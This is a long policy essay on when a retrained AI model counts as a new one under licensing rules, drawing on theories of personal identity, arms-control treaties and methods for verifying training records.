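Line 1 has the same form as the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that some grain does make the difference, though nobody can know which. Kit Fine had proposed in 1975 that there are many acceptable places to put the boundary. Line 1 is false wherever the boundary is put, but the step at which it fails varies with the choice.

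A legislature can act without settling this, because both theories allow it to pick a number. Legislatures do that when they set a voting age, even though people don't suddenly mature at that age. The fact that a slightly different figure would have worked as well is therefore a weak objection to a limit such as 10²³ FLOP. A stronger objection is that the limit applies to each change separately, so small changes can accumulate without exceeding it.

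### What matters might not be sameness

The most useful reply for a lawmaker comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and neither has the better claim. Yet Parfit thought this outcome was about as good for the man as ordinary survival. He concluded that what people care about in survival is certain links between earlier and later selves, rather than identity.

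Parfit described these links in two ways. Connectedness is the number of direct links, such as memories and intentions, between a person at one time and the same person at another. It comes in degrees, and he called it strong if at least half as many links hold as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing from the age of ten, and so have little connectedness with the girl she was, but she still has full continuity with that girl through a chain of ordinary days.

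The same two relations hold between versions of a model. Connectedness corresponds to how close a version is to the registered baseline, and continuity to an unbroken series of small updates. A rule that compares each release only with the previous one grants exemptions by continuity, so a model can stay exempt even after small updates have made it very different from the baseline. If the exemption exists because society can tolerate what M could do on the cut-off date, the regulator should measure connectedness to that M.

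Parfit's case also helps when a model branches. If one firm tunes M for law and another tunes it for chemistry, both versions can have what matters, and the regulator needn't decide which of them is M. Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that a thing continues as whichever later candidate is closest to it. Wiggins objected to such theories because whether two things are the same shouldn't depend on a third. This objection has practical importance in law, since under a closest-candidate rule the firm that tuned M for law could lose its exemption because a stranger published a version closer to M.

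Baber (2015) discusses André Gallois's view that when a thing splits, the resulting things are identical at some times and distinct at others. Baber tries to get the same results with fewer theoretical drawbacks by taking ordinary names to refer to stages of a thing and letting context determine how many things to count. A register could similarly count one M on the cut-off date and two versions a year later, and record how each version relates to the stage the developer registered.

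### A formal check on the tests

Identity is symmetric, which means that if A is B, then B is A. It is also transitive, as in line 2. Together these properties rule out rival branches, which is why the legal and chemistry versions can't both be M. The tests for exempt models can be checked against these properties:

| Test | Symmetric | Transitive | Can two different versions both pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
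| Matching weight hashes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parameter distance within a limit | Not quite | No | Yes |
| Capability-profile distance within a limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Descent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared ancestry | Yes | Only without merges | Yes |

Relative distance isn't quite symmetric because it divides by the length of the old weights. Moving from the weights (3, 4) to (3, 4.5) is a 10% change, but moving back is a 9.2% change.

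The failure of transitivity is more serious. Suppose the law allows each release to differ from the previous one by up to 5%, and a developer changes the weights by 4% each time, so every release passes. If every change goes in the same direction, the weights more than double after 18 releases. If the changes go in unrelated directions, they add up more slowly, and after 18 releases the weights differ from the original by about 17%.

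Descent is transitive, since a descendant's descendant is also a descendant. It runs only one way, so a patched version of M descends from M but not the reverse. Descent also has no built-in limit on how far a descendant can be from the original.

Shared ancestry is symmetric, and it is also transitive as long as every model has one parent, because each model then belongs to only one family. But if someone merges M with an unrelated model T, the merged model shares ancestry with both, though M and T share none with each other. An exemption that spread by shared ancestry could then pass from M to the merged model and from there to T.

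Only the hash test has the logical properties of identity, and a model fails it after even the smallest repair. But an exemption need not pass from one version to the next. A legislature can instead have each version judged by its relation to M₀. Two versions that are each within 5% of M₀ can then both be exempt, even if they are nearly 10% apart.

### Ten runs under the draft agreement

Suppose M's developer trains it further in ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each starting from the model produced by the one before. Every run processes about 214 billion tokens and stays below the draft agreement's cap of 10²³ FLOP. Together they add 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nine times the cap and about 14% of M's original compute.

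Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, this would not go unnoticed. Each run is above the monitoring threshold, so the coalition's technical body must receive the code, the data and an estimate of the compute before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can also ask for checkpoints and test the finished model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can pause a run or a whole class of runs. By the third application, the inspectors would have the figures they needed to add up the total compute.

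However, none of the fifteen articles requires them to do so. The agreement's summary describes a limit on "total training FLOP", but Article IV applies the cap to each run. The draft bars governments from breaking up chip clusters to get below the size that requires monitoring, and it restricts research on training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds, but neither rule covers ten ordinary runs in a row.

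An inspector could argue that the ten runs are one, because the draft's definition of a training run includes curriculum training, which gives a model its material in stages. This argument would probably work against a developer that had planned all ten together, but it would be much less convincing against one that had waited three months between runs and used different data each time.

The draft has a wider gap below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, where runs need no report or approval. Ninety-one runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would use the same total compute as the ten larger ones. They would take about 21 months on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. A monitored data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish them in about 25 hours. Inspectors there would notice, because they check what the chips are doing, but each run would be lawful.

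The coalition could close both gaps without renegotiating the agreement. Its technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, which the United States or China can veto. The body could propose that all training since the agreement took effect count toward the threshold for old models, including runs too small to need approval. Developers would then have to report those small runs too, at least for models near the threshold.

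### Three firms under the European guidelines

In Europe the steps can belong to different companies. Suppose Firm A, Firm B and Firm C train M further in turn, and each adds 30% of M's original compute, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Paragraph 63 of the European Commission's guidelines measures the one-third limit for outsiders against "the original model". The guidelines don't explain what that phrase means when one modification follows another. There are at least three ways to do the sum:

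| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own training, compared with M's | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Each firm's own training, compared with that of the model it received | 30% | 23% | 19% |
| All training since M, compared with M's | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Only the last method puts anyone over the limit. It would make Firm B a provider even though Firm A did half of the training, and Firm B might not know how much Firm A did.

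The wording fits the first method best, because paragraph 63 refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. A firm that stays under the limit also doesn't become a provider, so M's developer remains the only provider in the chain, which makes M the natural candidate for the original model. The second method would allow even more compute to be added over time. If each firm added 30% of the compute behind the model it received, the final model would have 2.2 times M's training compute, and no firm would have exceeded the limit.

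After Firm B's training, the model's total training compute is about 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If M's own developer had done that training, it would have had to notify the Commission, because paragraph 31 tells providers to track their compute throughout a model's lifecycle. But Firm B isn't a provider under the first method, and M's developer didn't do the training, so the guidelines leave it unclear who should notify. The Commission could still treat Firm B as a provider, since the one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change, but it would first have to find out about the chain.

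### Models that never stop changing

A model that updates its weights from use does not change in separate steps that can be counted. Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system are not substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance, even if the system later makes them by itself.

A licensing regime could try the same for exempt models and approve a range of future changes at registration. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider how this might work for general-purpose models. A developer would have to show, before release, that a given amount of fine-tuning can't change the model's behaviour beyond a certain limit. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will arrive soon. Until one does, a regulator would have to copy the model at fixed intervals and test each copy against the baseline.

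### Four remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. The inspector compares every version with M₀, however many releases lie in between, so the chain argument doesn't apply. Arms-control negotiators also used declared baselines for missiles. But repairs made in good faith gradually use up the permitted distance. A developer that has patched M for ten years may find that the next patch exceeds the limit, and have to undo an old change or apply for a licence.

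A running total adds up all the training a model has had since the cut-off date and never resets. With an allowance of 10²³ FLOP, it would stop the ten runs at the second, which would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Ordinary repairs would use little of the allowance. M's developer could fine-tune on 1 billion tokens 238 times, or once a month for almost twenty years. The total has to follow the weights and not the company, or each of the three European firms would start again at zero. When M branches, each branch starts with the total so far, and its later training is counted separately.

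However, a running total is a poor measure of effects. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made some models hostile would use about 1/77,000 of that allowance. This is the main reason to combine the total with a fixed baseline for behaviour.

An expiry date on the exemption limits how long small changes can accumulate, as the European grace period does. But it also ends the exemption for people who have changed nothing, including everyone who holds an untouched copy of an open model. It would be better if only the right to modify expired. After five years, for example, the registered file would stay exempt, but any newly trained version would need a licence.

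Periodic re-registration requires the developer to submit its current version every year or two. The draft agreement has a similar rule for hardware, under which governments must update their register of chip clusters every 90 days. For models, the effect depends on whether the new entry replaces the baseline. If it does, and each period allows a change of 10%, five periods allow 61%, so small changes still add up to a large one, with the regulator's approval. If the old baseline stays in force, re-registration is a useful source of information. It works poorly for open models whose developers have closed down or lost interest, because nobody is left to submit new versions.

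| Remedy | Ten runs in a row | Monthly repairs | Untouched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Stops them once the model has moved too far | Allows them until they add up to a large change | Stays exempt |
| Running total of 10²³ FLOP | Stops the second run | Allows almost twenty years of them | Stays exempt |
| Expiry of the whole exemption | Stops only the runs after the date | Ends them on the date | Loses its exemption |
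| Re-registration with a new baseline | Can allow all ten | Allows them indefinitely | Stays exempt if someone re-registers it |

A fixed baseline and a running total of training work well together because each catches changes the other can miss. Comparison with the baseline catches a model that changes a great deal after little training, and the running total catches a heavily trained model that still scores the same on the regulator's tests.

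### Changed and changed back

The two measures differ most clearly when a developer alters a model and then reverses the change. Suppose M's developer uses 9 × 10²² FLOP to train it in mathematics, and its reasoning score rises from 3.9 to 4.7. The developer later lowers the score back to 3.9. The score has moved by 1.6 in total, but the net change is zero.

Whether M should still be exempt depends on how the developer reversed the change. If it deleted the new version and reloaded the registered file, the hash matches, the weights contain none of the extra training, and the running total for those weights is zero. The philosopher Thomas White held that nothing that has ceased to exist can come back, and Hobbes used a version of the ship to argue against him that some things can. Restoring the exact file is the easy case for a regulator, who can safely reinstate an exemption that lapsed with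 the altered version.

The developer may instead have trained the new skill away. The weights then differ from M's, and if the second round used as much compute as the first, the running total is 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Tests of behaviour would show nothing unusual, but the skill may only be hidden. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by using existing methods to remove a set of facts from models, then fine-tuning the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their pre-removal accuracy on the rest. A version that behaves like M could therefore be a little fine-tuning away from abilities that M never had, and only the running total would give an inspector a reason to look for them.

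Neither route makes the altered version lawful for the time it existed. If that version was over the limit, the developer needed a licence for it. Copies may also have left the developer's premises before the developer changed it back.

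## How arms-control treaties told a modified weapon from a new one

Navies refit old ships and armies modernise old missiles, so governments that agree to limit each other's weapons also need rules for when a modified weapon counts as a new one. Three twentieth-century treaties exempted existing weapons but limited how far their owners could change them. The drafters had a large advantage over anyone writing such a rule for AI models, because a rival can watch a dockyard or a missile test from far away.

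### Seventy ships by name

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to halt a race to build battleships. Their treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the five could keep, with the tonnage of each. The three largest navies had to scrap almost all their others, including those under construction.

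A navy could rebuild a listed ship only to protect it from aircraft and submarines. It could add deck armour, or bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo explosions, as long as the ship's displacement grew by no more than 3,000 tons. It could not alter the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. The 3,000 tons was 7% of the registered tonnage for HMS Hood, the largest ship on the list, and 15% for the American Delaware. This limit covered all of a ship's refits together, so rebuilding in stages would not have let a navy add more. The 2025 draft agreement on AI lacks that safeguard, since it caps each training run separately.

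The treaty made a separate exception for HMS Renown, a battlecruiser of 26,500 tons, so that Britain could finish altering its armour, work it had started and then suspended. The same situation will arise under a licensing law for any model that is partway through post-training on the cut-off date. A broader exception let France and Italy thicken armour and fit larger guns within the same weight limit.

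The treaty also let each country turn two ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy used this for two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, but the finished carriers came to about 36,000 tons each. It justified the excess by adding the treaty's separate 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships. The treaty did not clearly rule out combining the two allowances.

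### A new type of missile

A treaty can list 70 ships by name, but a state may build hundreds of missiles to one design. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, therefore set rules for types of missile. It barred both countries from testing or deploying any new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, except that each could have one new type of light missile (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979).

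A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages from those tested by 1 May 1979, or if any stage used a different type of fuel (liquid or solid). It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

Under the rule, reducing a missile's payload usually did not make it a new type. A missile that flew with fewer warheads or decoys, and less fuel to match, remained the old type even if it became more than 5% lighter. A pruned copy of Model M is roughly comparable, because it too has had parts removed and none added.

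The one permitted new type also needed a baseline, but engineers change a missile a good deal during testing. The treaty fixed the stages and fuel at the first launch but left the other four values open until the 25th launch, or the last one before deployment if that came sooner. During the final twelve of those launches, none of the four could vary by more than 10%, and afterward the 5% limit applied. A regulator could similarly let a developer finish work on an AI model and then hold the developer to the version it releases.

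Separate limits covered what an old type could carry. Neither side could give it more warheads than it had already flown with. If an old type carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The drafters presumably worried that a missile with spare lifting power could be given more warheads later.

For bombers, the negotiators relied on features that a satellite could see. An aircraft built like a heavy bomber could stay out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to add such features to 31 tanker aircraft.

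### The SS-25

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-24 missile in October 1982 and declared it as its one permitted new type. It first flew the SS-25 in February 1983, according to a US government paper published by the Office of the Historian. The Soviet Union described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but the United States called it a forbidden second new type. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-25 by October 1985, and US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the deployment "an unquestionable violation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*.

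The argument was mostly about throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had set the SS-13's figure too low and the SS-25's too high.

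Suppose, to use invented weights, that American analysts credited the SS-13 with 600 kilograms and the SS-25 with 900, a difference of 50%. If the true figures were 720 and 750, the difference would be about 4% and the SS-25 would be legal. The analysts would have had to greatly underestimate one missile and overestimate the other, which seems unlikely, but Akhromeyev alleged exactly that.

Neither side published the measurements that would have settled whether a missile was modified or new. The Soviet Union did not disclose its missiles' specifications, so the United States relied on observations of test flights and on intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground. SALT II let each side encode this data unless the encoding impeded verification, but the treaty did not define what counted as impeding it. Soviet encoding reportedly increased sharply around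 1981, and American officials told the Washington Post that it was heaviest on the SS-25.

The data on the older missile, the SS-13, were also poor. *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985) cites an Arms Control Association report that American intelligence had less solid information on this missile, which the Soviet Union had deployed only in small numbers. Miller called the case a dispute about facts under a treaty whose wording was clear.

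The American government also argued, in the presidential directive *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), that the SS-25 was illegal even if it was an old type, because it broke the rule that a single warhead must weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. This argument relied on the same disputed estimates of what the SS-25 could lift.

The two countries could raise such disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission. It had no judge, so it could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union had answered American suspicions about new silos by supplying information that showed the silos held no missiles. This time, according to Miller, the Soviet Union would not discuss SALT II cases because the United States had never ratified the treaty. The White House directive, however, describes extensive exchanges in the commission. Either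 way, the Soviet explanations did not satisfy Washington.

On 27 May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, which the Senate had never ratified and which would already have expired if it had. Reagan (1987), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, gave the pattern of Soviet violations, including the SS-25, as the main reason for the decision. A few days after the announcement, Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s. In November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by deploying a bomber. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25, and no neutral body ever ruled on whether it was a new missile.

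### What START I changed

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, had its own definition of a new type, given in the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. The last column of the table applies that definition to two real submarine missiles, the Russian Bulava and the American Trident I, using measurements from *Bulava has six warheads* (2006).

| Feature | New under SALT II | New under START I | Bulava compared with Trident I |
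|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change | Same |
| Liquid or solid fuel | Any change | Any change | Same |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more | 14% heavier |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, without the front section | 12% longer |
| Length of first stage | Not listed | 10% or more | 16% shorter |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, first stage | 6% wider |
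| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more | Not given |

Four of the differences would each be enough to make the Bulava new relative to the Trident I. The 50% gain in throw-weight that the United States alleged for the SS-25 would not have made that missile new under START I unless its first stage had also changed.

The higher thresholds make sense because START I reversed the incentive under SALT II to call a missile old. A state could now gain by calling a missile new, since an existing type was tied to the warhead count already assigned to it. According to the US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the definition was meant to make a state do serious engineering and flight-testing before it could claim a new type.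 The missile also had to differ from every type declared earlier, though it could differ from one in fuel and from another in diameter. Moving a land-based missile to a submarine did not make it a new type.

The State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* also limited the throw-weight of an existing type to 21% above its initial value. A missile could therefore exceed this limit without qualifying as a new type.

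The protocol also guarded against a state understating a new missile's capacity by testing it with a light load. In at least one test, the missile's throw-weight had to be no lower than the calculated maximum it could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine-launched missile.

START I also supplied much of the information that had been missing in the SS-25 dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes the procedure:

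- Before signing, the two sides exchanged technical data on their missiles and bombers as of 1 September 1990. They updated the data every six months after the treaty took effect, and within five days of certain changes.
- Each side put its weapons on exhibition so that the other could measure them. For a new missile, the State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* required the owner to show the first stage separately.
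- Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check the updated data.
- Listing a figure did not mean that the other side accepted it, so either could challenge it later. The initial warhead counts and throw-weights were an exception, because the two sides had agreed on them.

The treaty also banned the encoding of telemetry, with limited exceptions. A later agreement listed by the Department of Defense covered the exchange of telemetry tapes. START data reproduced by the Acronym Institute list the SS-13 and the SS-25 separately. The separate entries settled how to count the missiles from then on but did not prove that they had differed by more than 5% under the old rule.

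### Which lessons carry over to models

The United States' trouble with the SS-13 is a good reason to collect full data on an exempt model before anyone has a motive to dispute the data. If a regulator holds only a hash of M's weights and the developer later loses the original file, an inspector can show that a new version differs from M but not by how much. The register would have to secure access to M's original weights, along with test results and test conditions.

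The treaties' precise definitions are also worth copying in any limit on parameter distance. SALT II specified which parts of a missile counted towards its throw-weight, and START I specified how to measure a first stage.

The Washington treaty let navies improve a ship's protection while freezing its main guns. A licensing law could similarly allow security repairs to an exempt model but freeze its scores on tests of a few dangerous abilities. It could also follow START I by treating whether a retrained M is a new model and whether it no longer qualifies for its exemption as separate questions.

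The short list of features is much harder to apply to AI models. A missile that carries more usually needs more fuel or a different engine, and either change tends to affect its size or weight. A similar list for models might include the number of layers, the number of weights, the tokenizer and the types of input. DeepSeek's R1 would pass as a modernised V3 under such a list because it kept V3's architecture and size, even though it became far better at mathematics.

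Adding test scores to the list would help, but a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the evaluator didn't find the right way to prompt it. Engineers can check a missile's test flights against a calculation of how much it could carry over 11,000 kilometres, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights the most it could do with better prompts, more tools or a little fine-tuning.

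START I relied on the cost of engineering to deter false claims that a missile was new. Some changes to a model cost almost nothing. If the law restricted a named model and defined it by its number of layers, the owner could duplicate a layer in minutes and call the result new. Developers of exempt models have the opposite incentive, as the parties to SALT II did, and will want to call heavily changed versions old.

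The treaties also depended on things that were hard to hide. A navy needs a dockyard to rebuild a battleship, and a state has to test-fly a missile many times before relying on it. But a developer can retrain M in an ordinary data centre, copy the result almost effortlessly and switch it on without any visible sign. Weinberger could give a number for the deployed SS-25s, but nobody can count the copies of an open model. The nearest equivalents to dockyards are large clusters of chips, which is why the draft AI agreement provides for monitoring them.

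The bomber rule fails for a related reason. A tanker without bomb equipment visibly can't do a bomber's job until someone refits it. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model makes no such visible difference, and Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning can undo the removal.

A domestic regulator could order a developer to hand over the baseline and the new version, a power Washington lacked in 1985, and a court could decide what the evidence showed. The regulator could also make the exemption conditional on disclosing the data. An agreement between the United States and China would again need both sides to cooperate. They would do better to exchange the baseline data before signing, as the START negotiators did, because a government that wants the agreement still has a reason to provide the data then.

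## Records that would prove a model's history

Baseline data establish an exempt model's starting point. A regulator also needs records of what has happened to the model since, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how much training it has had. Developers have to make these records while the training is happening. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that programmers can in principle rebuild ordinary software and regenerate its logs, but that training doesn't run the same way twice. The log kept during a run is therefore the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

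### One entry per change

The record for Model M would begin with the baseline hash, which the developer lodges with the regulator by the cut-off date. From then on, whoever changes the model adds an entry with these fields:

- the hash of each parent
- the operation and its settings
- the training compute in FLOP
- a commitment to the training data (a hash that doesn't reveal them)
- the operator's name and digital signature
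- the hash of the resulting weights
- a code that links the entry to the one before it

The linking code works like this, where H is a hash function:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If someone later alters entry 2, its code changes, and so does every code after it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the same principle to detect edited, deleted and reordered entries. A developer that held the only copy of the chain could still rewrite it and recompute the codes, so the regulator or a public log must keep a copy of the latest code.

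Here is a short record for M, with invented hashes cut to four characters and the signatures and linking codes left out:

| Entry | Operator | Parents | Operation | Training compute | Data commitment | Resulting hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | – | Registers the baseline | – | – | a41f |
| 1 | Developer | a41f | Rounds the weights to 4 bits | None | None | b7c2 |
| 2 | Developer | a41f | Fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5d09 | c90d |
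| 3 | Outside firm | a41f | Fine-tunes on 2 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 81ee | d35e |
| 4 | Developer | c90d, d35e | Averages the two, half each | None | None | e118 |

The merged model in entry 4 has had 1.26 × 10²¹ FLOP of training since the cut-off date, because both fine-tunes count towards the total. That is a little over 1% of the 10²³ FLOP that the draft international agreement allows for one run on an old model.

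An inspector who has the parent models can check the rounding and the averaging by repeating them and comparing hashes. The two fine-tunes are harder to check. A signature proves who claimed the figure of 1 billion tokens, but the true figure could be 100 billion.

### What developers already record

Most developers keep much of this information for their own use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common tools. MLflow logs the settings and results of each training run, DVC identifies the exact bytes of every data and model file, and Weights & Biases is a commercial service for tracking experiments. These tools are meant to help engineers repeat their own work, not to convince a suspicious outsider. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that existing systems offer either detailed histories that nobody can verify or unalterable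 logs that omit what happened to individual training examples.

Tools for signing models are more developed. Sigstore, a free service for open-source software, checks a signer's identity through an existing online account and records each signature in a public log. According to *Sentry*, the signed statement lists the files and their hashes. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way. Someone who downloads a signed model can check who signed it and whether it has changed since, but the signature need not cover any claim about the model's parents.

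A bill of materials can fill that gap. It lists a piece of software's components in machine-readable form, and the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets. Both let a developer name a model's ancestors, but neither checks that they are the right ones.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) combines these pieces. Its training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, chip type, and the run's times and output hashes. The developer signs the claims through Sigstore and ties them to the hash of the finished model. Before a company uses the model, an automatic gate checks the evidence and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. The paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet. An identity rule would also need the amount of compute and a separate field for the parent model, which the list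 of claims doesn't include.

Model-sharing sites keep much thinner records. Hugging Face, the largest such site, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The field for naming a model's parent is optional, and the site doesn't verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of the models had no documented parentage. Some of those models presumably have no parent, so the share with missing entries is lower by an unknown amount. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

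A completed field can also mislead. In September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. Even an honest entry usually names a repository rather than a hash, and the repository's owner can replace the files.

### What the law would require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a record by law. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model's design, training process, data and compute, keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice adds the names of any models that the new model modifies and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a hash. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

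The Act requires the least documentation for the models whose history matters most here. Under the grace period for older models, a company could retrain an exempt model without having to describe any changes until August 2027. The Act also excuses developers of free, open-source models from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

Developers report the compute figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds no independent way to verify them in the EU's rules, the UK's voluntary scheme or the American reporting order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

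The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter. The reports and checkpoints it requires for runs above 10²² FLOP would supply most of the fields in M's record, but smaller runs would leave no entry. The coalition's technical body would also approve in advance a set of small changes the developer could make during a run, and the developer would have to report each change it made. The body could refuse a run if it didn't get enough access to the data.

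### Rerunning part of a training run

Suppose M's developer reports fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens but used 100 billion. An ancestry test would still match the result to M. Parameter distance tracks compute too loosely to show which figure is true, so the inspector has to check the training itself.

Repeating the whole training run doesn't reproduce the original model, even with the same data in the same order. Chips add numbers in slightly different sequences, so the rounding errors differ, and the differences grow. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a small image classifier. The repeated model was 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model. Making the software more predictable reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Repeating one step at a time from saved weights gave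 an error of only 0.1%.

Their solution is to check short segments:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and records which data it used between checkpoints.
2. It signs the record and publishes it, or has someone timestamp it, so that it can't change the record later.
3. The inspector chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training up to the next one.
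4. If the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint, the segment passes.

The starting weights need proof too. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test can check the claim. In the experiments, the test detected training after an average of seven steps in one network and one step in another. If the weights came from an earlier model, Jia and colleagues require a proof for that model as well, and for each one before it, back to a random start. Few exempt models could meet that requirement, since most developers never prepared such proofs. An identity rule doesn't need proofs that go back so far, because the chain only has to reach the baseline hash.

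*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to laws and treaties. Chips would save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each copy. This problem is harder than the one addressed by Jia and colleagues, who wanted to stop a thief from claiming a model without paying to train it. A company or government evading a treaty might spend more on forging a record than it spent on training the model.

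Shavit also saw that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, and proposed that every run start from random weights generated by a known method. A regime that allows further training of exempt models can't use that remedy, because that training starts from an earlier model. It has to link the entries for the separate runs and add up their compute.

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added another check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A model temporarily fits its most recent training examples unusually well, so an inspector can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used.

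The early schemes turned out to be breakable. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would cost at least as much as training, but later researchers constructed records that passed for less, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*. Their own system draws segments at random, using a number that doesn't exist until after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. If a share s of the segments is fake and the inspector checks k of them,

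chance of catching the forgery ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a developer fakes a tenth of the segments, checking ten at random will catch it at least 65% of the time, and checking 44 will catch it at least 99% of the time. These rates hold only if the developer commits to the whole run before learning which segments were drawn. The system saves storage by drawing segments after each pass through the data and deleting the rest, which conflicts with that condition.

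For M, storage would be a burden. A run of 240 billion tokens, the most the draft agreement's cap allows, takes 60,000 steps at 4 million tokens a step. One checkpoint, including the running averages the training algorithm needs to resume, fills about 840 gigabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps takes 50 terabytes, and the inspector needs a sixth of the original run's compute to check ten segments. Saving one every 100 steps takes 500 terabytes, but the inspector can then check 44 segments with about 7% of the run's compute.

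Nguyen and colleagues tested their system only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the inspector first trained a reference model to learn what honest training looks like. No regulator would train such a model for M. Even with the reference model, forged runs that replayed genuine training statistics passed every statistical detector they tried. The segment checks caught these runs and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

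*OVIG*, the scheme for outsourced training, is closer to practical use. It compares the corrections computed in each training step (the gradients) instead of the weights, because small adjustments to the weights can hide a deviation. It sets its tolerance using honest training runs repeated on ten different chips. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It stopped every attack tested, including one tailored to stay within the tolerance. Each older method in the comparison, including the one by Jia and colleagues, failed against the tailored attack at least once. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage almost 2,000-fold for a Qwen3 model, and the whole system added 14.3% computing overhead.

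Governments haven't settled on any of these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four include cryptographic proof of training, and three, among them the draft agreement, include rerunning declared work. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need.

Even a perfect proof of M's training history would not reveal where the training text came from. M's developer could secretly train a much stronger model, have it write 1 billion tokens of text and fine-tune M on them. The record would correctly show a small fine-tune with the right parent and compute, and rerunning segments of the training would confirm it. To find the stronger model, an inspector would have to ask where the text came from or notice the chips used to train that model.

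### Checking what the chips are doing

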